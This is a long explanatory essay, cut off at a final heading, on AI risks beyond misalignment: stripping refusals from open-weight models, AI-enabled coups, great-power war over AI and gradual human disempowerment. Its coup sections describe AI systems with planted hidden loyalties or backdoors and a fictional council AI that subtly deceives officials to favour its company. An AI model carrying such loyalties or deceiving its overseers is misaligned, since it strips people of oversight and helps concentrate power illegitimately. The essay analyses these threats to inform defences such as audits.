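A model can also refuse to help. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company can notice a suspicious customer. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors a longer stretch of their activity.

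These protections work because the model runs on the company's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy and train it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. One of Herd's readers pointed out that this is easy with current open models and barely affects their abilities. Nobody can close these users' accounts, watch their conversations or withdraw their copies when a problem comes to light. Once the refusals are gone, a well-aligned model does what the person running it wants, including in the worst cases of the many-actors calculation.

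Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive this kind of tampering. Some of Herd's readers hoped that the researchers would succeed or that governments would ban the most dangerous open models in time. Another reader saw no way to give a system a conscience that a bad actor with full control of the hardware and software couldn't remove.

If open models stay behind the best closed ones, defenders get some warning. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open models were a year behind, defenders using the best models could handle tasks about six times as long as attackers using open ones could. Defenders could spend that year fixing flaws that the open models would later find. But a hospital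 without the staff to install the fixes would benefit little, and a year is a short time to prepare for a new pathogen.

Keeping the most capable models on company servers permanently would stop outsiders from removing the models' refusals and would keep N small, but it would also concentrate power in the companies that run them.

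## Could a small group use obedient AI to seize a state?

A company that keeps the best AI to itself could use it against the government, and a government that controls the company could use the AI against everyone else. *AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how this might happen even if the AI works as intended.

### Why have coups needed so many people?

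In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers suddenly remove the government by force. In an executive coup, a legitimate head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists, so it is hard to say exactly when the coup happened. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

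Officers need soldiers to carry out a coup. Davidson follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh in thinking that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, because nobody wants to fight their own army. Their support therefore depends on whether they expect the coup to succeed. A tenth of an army can sometimes defeat a government that most of the army prefers, because the others don't know how many of their colleagues share their view. Officers also need cooperation from the rest of society once they take power. After one coup in Ghana, so many parts of society were unhappy that the officers ended up handing power back to a more democratic government.

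A president needs officials to carry out policies and police to enforce them. Some of these people will refuse to do terrible things, and others will help only if the president offers an ideology or a plausible excuse, which limits what the president can openly try.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, the chance rises to about 77%. The inputs are invented, and 0.6% is probably too low because plotters choose people they trust, but the chance of staying secret clearly depends heavily on the size of the group.

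AI could greatly reduce the number of people needed to seize a state. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. If AI did this work, nobody would have to convince a workforce that the project was at least acceptable. This would matter most in the army. Davidson thinks an American president would get very little help from today's soldiers in a coup, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Robot soldiers, however, would have whatever loyalties someone had given them.

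### How could AI help the plotters?

One of the three mechanisms the report describes is AI that is openly loyal to a few leaders. A government could buy military and administrative systems that follow the head of state's orders, and everyone involved would know it. Davidson thinks programming military robots this way might be completely legal under current American law.

Another is hidden loyalty, like that of the election commission's AI that secretly served the president. If such an AI helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to systems that the government later buys. Davidson thinks it might be enough for 10% of systems to have this loyalty if the other 90% do nothing in a confusing constitutional crisis.

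The last mechanism is exclusive access, where a group has far better AI than its opponents. The group could get better advice on political strategy, design new weapons or, as Hadshar suggests, hack many military systems at once. The AI would need no special loyalty to the group, since it would only be helping its users.

The most dramatic kinds of takeover need very capable AI. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says that the hidden-loyalty route more or less requires AI that does most AI research, and that many of the other routes depend on robots that can match soldiers on the ground. Simpler drones might be enough if the plotters also had some legitimacy, such as the support of a sitting president. Without it, the regular army could take control back. Using existing systems for surveillance and censorship could make democratic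 backsliding worse, but wouldn't give one person complete control.

### A president with an automated army

An executive coup of the kind Davidson describes could begin when a president wins a fair election while the state is replacing officials and soldiers with AI. The contracts require the new systems to follow the executive's instructions, which sounds reasonable because officials already take orders from the president. The president gets advice from the most capable AI available and denies the opposition access to it. Then a court rules that the president has broken the law.

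A ruling against the president has force today because most officials and officers would obey it. AI replacements would obey the president instead, and few people would be left to resign in protest. In Venezuela, the struggle between the leader and the opposition went back and forth, and the leader was in jail at one point. A president with loyal AI systems and much better advice would give opponents fewer chances to recover. Elections might not help either, because Davidson expects the danger to appear and be settled within a single four-year period.

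The weakest part of this scenario is the start, because a legislature has to pay for the systems, generals have to accept them, and a company has to build them. Davidson notes that people in government have different interests, and that the company would notice if officials asked for strange restrictions on how its AI behaves. The company could then object or go public. But a rival's military progress could push a country to deploy the systems before settling the command structure.

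### A company that the state can't do without

In Hadshar's fictional story, a company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that does AI research as well as people can, and its rivals are only months behind. The American government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

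By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with another large AI company, but the council's models predict that this would cause economic collapse, and the proposal is abandoned. The models are subtly serving Apex, and less advanced models can't detect it. By 2035, the executives could take over the council and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't bother because every major decision already favors them.

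In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander says he can't construct a coherent scenario for a coup by an AI company. It would require a conspiracy among the chief executive, several people on the alignment team and the security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares it to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors, which is rare because too many people would have to agree. He finds a government coup scarier, though he thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and stop it.

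This is a good objection when human researchers do most of the company's work. It gets weaker as AI takes over that work, because a plot then needs fewer people and fewer people could notice it. Davidson's hidden-loyalty route becomes feasible at about the same time. So much of the risk depends on the checks the company has put in place before AI does most of the research.

The Apex story also uses the word "coup" loosely, since nobody seizes anything. If the executives had no secret plan and the council simply came to rely on their systems, the story would describe gradual disempowerment.

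### What probabilities have people published?

In an interview first published in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years was "10% or something". He said existing political trends without AI would give perhaps 2%, so he attributes most of the danger to AI. His reasons were fast progress in AI, a lack of interest in regulating AI companies, and the difficulty of constraining the president.

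The host then asked about the next five years, and Davidson said there was a risk but gave no figure. We can't work one out from the 10% over 30 years, because he thinks the danger will peak during the change to an automated economy and army and could then fall to almost nothing. Assuming a constant yearly risk would give about 1.7% over five years, which could be much too high or much too low, depending on when that change comes.

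Hadshar calls the probability of extreme power concentration "high enough to be very concerning", but doesn't give a number. By extreme power concentration, she means a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. No single institution makes all those decisions today, so taking over one government would be only a step towards that.

Alexander gives a number, but it covers more than coups. He puts a 20% chance on the first AI that people can no longer stop eliminating humanity. In worlds where that doesn't happen, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential. The 30% includes regimes with abhorrent values, but also partly misaligned AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so it is only an upper limit on the chance he would give a disastrous coup in those worlds.

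In October 2025, on questions that didn't mention AI, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the United States wouldn't be a democracy by 2030 and a 3% chance that Donald Trump would be in power beyond 2028. The 25% is far above Davidson's 2% for a coup without AI, even though it covers a much shorter period. This is probably because a country can stop qualifying as a democracy long before anyone has complete control of it, and can recover afterwards.

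Converting Davidson's 10% into a probability of existential catastrophe requires further assumptions. If a quarter of such coups (an invented figure) led to a permanent regime that controlled the world's future, they would add 2.5 percentage points to n, the probability of catastrophe from dangers other than misalignment. His estimate also leaves out coups in other countries. Because it includes worlds where misaligned AI takes over first, dividing it by 1 − m would raise it somewhat.

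### Could the new regime last forever?

Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, but it fell after 12. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, looks at why regimes have fallen and whether the same causes could still bring down a regime that runs on AGI. Regimes have fallen because other states invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed what people valued, or soldiers and officials rebelled or stood aside while others did.

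AI could deal with most of these. Written instructions can't cover every question, but an AI that had spent years learning the ruler's views could predict what the ruler would have wanted in a new situation. The regime could keep copies of the AI in many places, so that no local accident would destroy them all, and use standard error correction to stop the data from decaying. AI systems aligned with the ruler's goals would do the work of the soldiers and officials, so the regime wouldn't depend on people who age or on generals who could change sides.

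The AI systems' values might still drift as they learned new things. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest using a fresh copy of the original system for important decisions, resetting systems regularly, and having many copies vote. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least three would go wrong would be about one in 100,000. But voting doesn't protect against a flaw that all the copies share. To guard against such a flaw, the regime could keep its systems away from any question that might change their values, and in the extreme case stop progress in philosophy altogether.

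An analysis cited in *AGI and Lock-in* found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, although succession seems to have been a major cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. If that estimate is right, a dictator would gain more from having nobody inside the regime who could rebel than from not ageing. People outside the regime would also lose much of their power, because strikes have no effect when machines do all the work.

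To be permanent, a regime would need a very low risk of falling each year. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. For an even chance of surviving a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden and his colleagues reply that a regime wouldn't need such a low risk at the start. It could first make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to make itself safe for centuries. They are most confident about a regime lasting millions of years on Earth, since it could give up economic growth and new technology to avoid change.

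Their conclusion is about what would be feasible, and they mostly leave aside how likely it is. They also assume that the institution dominates the world militarily and economically, or that most of the world's powers agree to set it up. A coup in one country meets neither condition. Davidson imagines China's leader using AI to secure control of China indefinitely while the United States stays democratic. He would call that a permanent loss for the world, but it is a smaller loss than a single regime ruling everybody. Alternatively, a country far ahead in AI could install its own representatives in other governments, perhaps by selling those governments AI systems with hidden loyalties.

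The argument also depends on alignment. If a ruler's AI didn't reliably share the ruler's goals, it couldn't preserve them, and misaligned AI might end up in charge instead. Solving alignment would therefore solve one of the hardest technical problems in building a permanent dictatorship.

### Who would stop them?

Almost everyone with power today would lose it if a small group seized control, so legislators, generals, rival companies and foreign governments all have a reason to resist. No company currently earns even 1% of the world's income. Foreign governments could support the opposition, though attacking a nuclear-armed state would be extremely dangerous.

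Competition between AI developers also makes a coup less likely. If several companies have equally good AI, leaders from several of them would have to plot together, which Davidson thinks is much less likely than one person trying alone. They would also have to agree on who gets to rule. Misaligned AI systems might cooperate more easily, since companies that train their AI in similar ways could all produce the same fault. So having many developers protects better against a coup than against an AI takeover.

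This protection disappears if one developer gets far ahead, for example because its AI improves itself faster than its rivals' systems do. Hadshar also warns that people who expect someone else to seize power may try to do it first. Leaders' competing ambitions could then bring a coup forward.

Fear of the AI is another deterrent. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take that power. The plotters would have to trust the AI, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. A cautious general might decide against a coup because of that risk, which solving alignment would remove.

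### Could AI refuse to help?

Soldiers and officials would lose their power to refuse orders, so the most direct safeguard is to give that power to AI. Davidson suggests building AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. A government staffed by them could be harder to corrupt than one staffed by humans, because they couldn't be frightened and would have no families to threaten. He thinks a country that managed this could become much safer from coups than any democracy is today, although its people could still vote to give up democracy.

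This requires more than intent alignment with whoever is giving the orders. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, William MacAskill describes a range from an AI that only obeys to one with goals entirely its own. He wants something in between, with some broadly uncontroversial values, and he considers an attempted seizure of power one of the situations where an AI's character matters most. But he also takes the case for complete obedience seriously. An AI with no goals of its own has less reason to seek power, and if it ever does pursue a goal of its own, its developers know that something has gone wrong. An AI that disobeys because it thinks the president is a tyrant is harder to judge, because it might be right or it might have a hidden aim.

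It may also not be enough for AI systems to refuse to take part. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the systems carry out the coup while the rest do nothing, so an AI that only refuses does not stop it. Reporting the plot to legislators and judges would help more, if they can still act. Telling an AI to follow the law offers weak protection against an executive coup, because the leader changes the law along the way.

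Developers have adopted some of this. MacAskill says Anthropic and OpenAI both have teams working on their models' character. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This is the right kind of rule, since the company's own leaders are among the people it has to stop. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and said some specialised models don't fully fit it. An exception would matter most for military systems.

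### Audits and shared access

A written rule doesn't help if someone has secretly trained the AI to ignore it. *Here Are The Pathways* lists audits for hidden loyalties among the ways to prevent a coup, and cites experiments showing that language models can carry backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Auditors could test the model's behaviour, study its internal workings and check its training data.

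Davidson wants researchers to practise this as a contest. One team tries to plant a hidden loyalty and another tries to find it, with different rules about how much of the training process each can touch or inspect. That would show which records a company has to keep for an audit to work. In July 2025 he said that no outside organisation, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, was doing this kind of certification. He expected demand to come eventually from governments and armies, which would want proof that the systems they buy aren't secretly loyal to someone else.

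Audits don't help against exclusive access or open loyalty. To counter exclusive access, Hadshar suggests releasing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. An opposition party with the same AI adviser as the president would be much harder to outmanoeuvre. But wide release also helps the would-be terrorists discussed in the previous section, so sharing the most dangerous systems with only a few institutions seems better.

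Open loyalty is a matter for contracts and military purchasing rules. Davidson suggests that companies include monitoring in their terms for selling AI to governments. The companies could justify it as a way to catch the AI's mistakes, and it would also catch people giving the AI illegal orders. This is delicate, because a private company has no obvious right to supervise an elected government.

The best time to introduce these safeguards is probably before anyone wants to get around them. Davidson doubts that a chief executive would remove a sensible check today just to make a coup possible years later. If the checks don't slow ordinary work, the executive may never get close enough to power for a coup to look possible.

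Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and, by September 2025, one public grant programme, worth $4 million. She also points out that protecting against one group can help another. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for the officials overseeing them.

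## Could controllable AI lead to war between great powers?

A government that keeps firm control of the most capable AI may be safe from a coup by its own generals, but other governments have to worry about how it will use that AI. A rival that expects to be unable to defend itself in a few years might attack while the two are still evenly matched.

### Why attack a country that hasn't attacked you?

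War between rational states is puzzling because it destroys things both sides want. If they roughly agree on who would win, they could divide what is in dispute accordingly, without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they may fail to do so is a commitment problem. No higher authority can make a state keep its promises, and a state that is growing stronger will be able to demand better terms later.

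Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The first has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but only a 10% chance once its rival has advanced AI. Each side would suffer losses of 0.15 in a war, whoever wins. The first state can therefore expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 from fighting now. If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 from fighting and won't settle for less. That would leave the first state with at most 0.25, so it does better by attacking now.

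Both sides would still prefer a binding deal to war. War now gives them 0.35 each, so any such deal that gave the declining state between 0.35 and 0.65 would be better for both. The rival might sincerely offer 0.4, but once it has its AI, nothing would hold it to that offer. To prevent the war, it has to bind itself or hand over something of lasting value now. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which Fearon interprets as compensation of this kind.

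In this simple version, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the fall is 0.4 and the combined cost is 0.3, so it attacks. Fearon's model covers many periods and has a more complicated condition, but war in that model also depends on how large the decline is compared with the costs.

A declining state may choose war because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't credibly promise not to. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the First World War, but it made them much more willing to risk war.

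A country that already has advanced AI could also strike first. If it has a 90% chance of winning a war now but only a 50% chance after its rival catches up, fighting now is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth at most 0.65. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) judges that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one, but that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

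### What does alignment change?

These calculations assume that the AI obeys its owner. An army can't rely on a system that may ignore orders, so solving alignment would make AI a dependable military advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, gives better than even odds that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other countries could no longer make that country keep its promises.

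Whether alignment makes war more or less likely depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival's AI will be too unreliable for military use, in which case power stays balanced and the declining state gets half of what is in dispute. Across both possibilities, waiting has an expected value of up to 0.375, slightly more than fighting. But if the rival makes its AI reliable, waiting is worth only 0.25, so the declining state attacks.

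Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival loses control of unreliable AI and both states end up with nothing. Waiting is then worth at most 0.125 to the declining state, so fear of a takeover gives it an even stronger reason to strike. Solving alignment raises the maximum value of waiting to 0.25, which isn't enough to prevent war if fighting is worth 0.35. It would be enough if war were slightly more damaging. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.22, fighting would be worth 0.28, while waiting would be worth up to 0.16 without alignment and 0.32 with it.

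Shared fear of losing control also gives both governments a reason to slow down together. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a set of game-theory models to include dangers such as misalignment and misuse, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma like Herd's. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will.

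Solving alignment could give countries a reason to race to superintelligence even if they trust each other to hold back. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, and racing alone is worth 4 if the AI is certain to obey but only 2 if it might not. While the AI might disobey, a country that trusts the other to hold back will do the same. Once alignment is solved, it would gain more by racing. But Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to increase the risk of great-power conflict and undermine liberal democracy. Solving alignment removes neither danger, so racing could still be a mistake.

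### Can threats of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state's survival is at risk whether a rival keeps or loses control of a superintelligence. It predicts that states will therefore threaten any project that seems likely to give one country dominance.

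The threats escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already the default because AI projects are so easy to damage. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and they estimate that building one deep underground can take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

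One objection is that governments have no clear threshold for when to attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that the United States could keep adding computing power in small steps, none of which would justify a strike by China. Delaney also responds that vague thresholds can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot jets down.

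Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the vagueness is dangerous because each side would search the other's AI programme for signs of a breakthrough, using intelligence too unreliable to justify a war. Mazarr also argues that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on each being ready to attack first. A government that can always retaliate can wait to see whether an alarm is false, but one that has to stop a rival's AI before it is finished may feel unable to wait.

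It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A government could also bury its data centres or spread training across many sites. Delaney replies that computing is still very concentrated, and that protecting it would delay the leading country, perhaps long enough for its rival to catch up.

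Better security for AI projects could make a crisis more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would rest entirely on threats of missile attack. But strong security also stops terrorists and criminals from stealing the models.

### Could AI undo nuclear retaliation?

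In the first example, the declining state prefers peace once war would do more than 0.2 of damage to each side, and a nuclear war would surely do much more. A state would therefore attack only if it believed that it could keep its attack small, or that AI was about to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways that AI might remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. New sensors could reveal hidden submarines, AI could locate mobile missile launchers, and a much better missile defence could stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Fearon considers such possibilities in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) and thinks AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence.

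His main reason is that a disarming strike has to destroy almost all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, including those on submarines, trucks and bombers and those buried underground. Suppose a country has 300 warheads in separate places and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker's chance of destroying them all is about 5%. Raising that to 90% would take about a 99.97% chance per warhead. These numbers are invented, and real failures wouldn't be independent, since a method that finds one submarine might find them all. But the attacker couldn't rehearse the operation at full scale, so even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate the chance of success.

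The defender could also adapt by adding decoys or moving submarines into large lakes where hostile navies can't follow. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon notes that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet still can't safely invade it.

Fearon's argument is strongest for AI that is very clever but still needs people and factories to build its weapons, because rivals then have time to respond. It is weaker for a mature superintelligence. Fearon admits he doesn't know what could be done about an AI able to brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he thinks this far-fetched. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being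 improbable.

Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who fear a disarming strike may be quick to launch in a crisis even if their fear is mistaken. Fearon expects conflicts between nuclear powers to work like auctions, in which the side willing to accept the higher risk of nuclear escalation often wins. An AI race would make these conflicts more dangerous if it convinced both governments that their survival was at stake.

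A country that fears it is falling behind might also let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system, designed to help ensure retaliation after a successful first strike, is a partial precedent. Alignment wouldn't make this safe, because a perfectly obedient system would still carry out a policy that officials wrote before the crisis, and it might do so in response to false data from an enemy's cyberattack.

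### Why might the rivals hold back?

Unlike the declining state in the first example, real governments don't know whether a rival's AI will transform the balance of power. If that state thought power might instead stay even, with the two sides splitting what they are disputing equally, it would attack only if it were at least 60% sure that its rival would gain the advantage. According to Rendall and colleagues, policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which is bad for preparing against rogue AI but may reduce the risk of preventive war.

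In October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors wrote that China didn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection, suggests that China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then to copy the technology and apply it better. Attacking American data centres would make that harder.

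The American side is less reassuring. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would worsen existing tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Powell (2006) shows that Fearon's different commitment problems have closely related causes. One of these problems concerns territory that is itself a source of power, as Taiwan would be for any country that gained control of its chip factories. A war over Taiwan could also start for older reasons and then spread to AI infrastructure, in which case it would be unclear how much AI was to blame.

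Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, without a single moment when one country could seize control of the world, so a country that fell behind would have time to respond. But he accepts that the danger would grow if leaders came to believe that a single profound threshold lay ahead, and AI that speeds up its own development is the most obvious way that could happen.

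Uncertainty can also lead to war. Fearon's other explanation for war is that states know things about their own strength that they can't convincingly reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without exposing its plans, and the Russians might not have believed it anyway. AI could make such mistakes more common, because states can use satellites to count a rival's tanks but not to find out what its AI models can do.

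### Could the leader make a believable promise?

Transparency and promises could address both of Fearon's problems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its rivals if it gained a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be very hard if rivals were sure they would be dominated, but more feasible if they were unsure.

In the example, suppose the leader promises an equal split. If the declining state is certain that the leader will gain the advantage, it must see at least a 40% chance that the leader will keep this promise. If it is only 70% sure that the leader will gain the advantage, a chance of about 14% is enough.

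A leader may convince a rival more easily by sharing technology than by promising to share wealth later. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can resume the race if the leader cheats, so the deal can hold without an outside enforcer. But when the rewards of leading are high, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

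Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a new AI without this rule. This guarantee depends on alignment, because an unreliable system couldn't provide it. But the AI would have to put the rule above its owner's later orders, which goes beyond intent alignment, and China would need a way to check that the rule was real. American leaders might also be reluctant to accept such a limit.

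Inspectors could look for advanced chips. Miles Brundage, also in the Perry World House collection, notes that these chips come from a few suppliers and can perform only a limited number of calculations per second. Countries could try to account for most of that capacity and keep the unexplained share small. This wouldn't reveal everything, because a better algorithm can get more out of the same chips.

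Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that examine code on site and report only whether a project has broken the rules, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets. This is a promising use of aligned AI, but both governments would have to be sure that the inspector wasn't secretly loyal to the other.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rely less on agreements. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Rivals would be less tempted to strike a resilient industry because an attack would be unlikely to achieve much.

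### How likely is war, and would it be an existential catastrophe?

War's contribution to the remaining risk is the probability of an AI-related great-power war multiplied by the probability that such a war permanently ruins humanity's future. To use invented figures, if both probabilities were 10%, war would add one percentage point. If the second were 50% instead, war would add five. Estimating war's contribution therefore requires both probabilities.

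Delaney gives some of the most explicit numbers on the route to war:

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happens, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

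Multiplying these gives 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will work roughly as its supporters predict. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Neither figure is a probability of war. Even in the second case, China might use only cyberattacks, and the United States might respond by moving its training underground instead of fighting.

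Other published figures combine the chance of war with the chance that a war kills most people. Christiano gives a 9% chance that most people die without an AI takeover, but this covers terrorism as well as war. If half of that 9% came from war, and one war in ten killed most people, the chance of war within ten years of powerful AI would have to be 45%. That is hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely. For the chance of war to be below 10%, more than 45% of such wars would have to kill most people.

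Neither the 2020 survey nor MacAskill's remark about great-power war helps answer whether controllable AI could lead to such a war. The survey reports its war scenario only as a share of the total risk, and MacAskill's remark may include takeovers by misaligned AI.

A limited exchange of missiles over data centres would be terrible but wouldn't come close to ending civilisation. A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly, and many more could starve if smoke blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests. The survivors might still rebuild, and Delaney leaves open how bad such a war would be for the long-term future. AI could make the war worse by adding new weapons, such as engineered pathogens.

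A war could also leave most people alive but without control over their future, if the winner had the only advanced AI and no rival could resist. Forecasters should count that outcome under either war or lock-in, not both.

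## Could people lose power gradually even if every AI serves its owner?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and others, argues that people could also lose control of their future without anybody attacking them. Institutions serve people partly because they need people, it argues. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea spreads only if people pay attention to it. If AI does all of this better, people can rely only on deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice, which Kulveit and his co-authors expect to weaken too. They say that making each AI follow its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this loss of control, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

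### Why would institutions stop needing people?

Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by saying that there is always more useful work to do, and that even someone worse than a machine at everything can find a task worth paying for at some wage. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud accepts this in principle but doubts it would help much. Employing people is a hassle, so few companies would want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Once AI surgeons are much better than human ones, letting a person operate would seem reckless. The wage at which someone is worth hiring could also fall below the cost of feeding them. Investors would then have little reason to pay for education, which would leave people even less able to compete.

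Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years mainly because free, educated people made countries richer and stronger. In one account he cites, Prussia began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because it needed them to fight in armies with muskets. The elites resisted, but competition with other states forced them to go along. If machines do the work and the fighting, competition could push governments to treat their citizens worse.

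Duvenaud also gives a more recent example from Canada, where he says the government had to end COVID lockdowns sooner than public health officials wanted because it needed people back at work. Truckers who objected to a vaccine rule could drive to the capital and honk for weeks, but in an automated economy they wouldn't have trucks. People living on a state income would also have plenty of time to campaign for a bigger one, often at another group's expense. Duvenaud expects governments to respond to the unrest by restricting protest.

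Culture is the least developed part of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson praises its point that a society that runs on AI could prosper with a culture that made its members miserable or useless. Until now, cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. AI systems would also produce much of the culture, and eventually some of it would be for other AI systems.

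When OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users had become attached to it that the company changed its plans. Duvenaud admits that nobody lost power, since the users got what they wanted, but he uses the case to show that people may themselves demand more resources for AI.

When people lose power in one area, they can become less able to protect themselves in others. Workers who lose their jobs can no longer strike, and they have less money to support a newspaper or a political campaign. If most news then comes from a few companies' AI systems, voters may not hear about policies that would help them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this process starts with culture, because people's values shape their politics, politics shapes economic regulation, and lax regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which changes culture again. As evidence, it says that social media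 algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, citing a 2014 work. That is thin support for a large claim, and researchers still dispute how much these algorithms change people's votes.

### What happens if every AI does its job?

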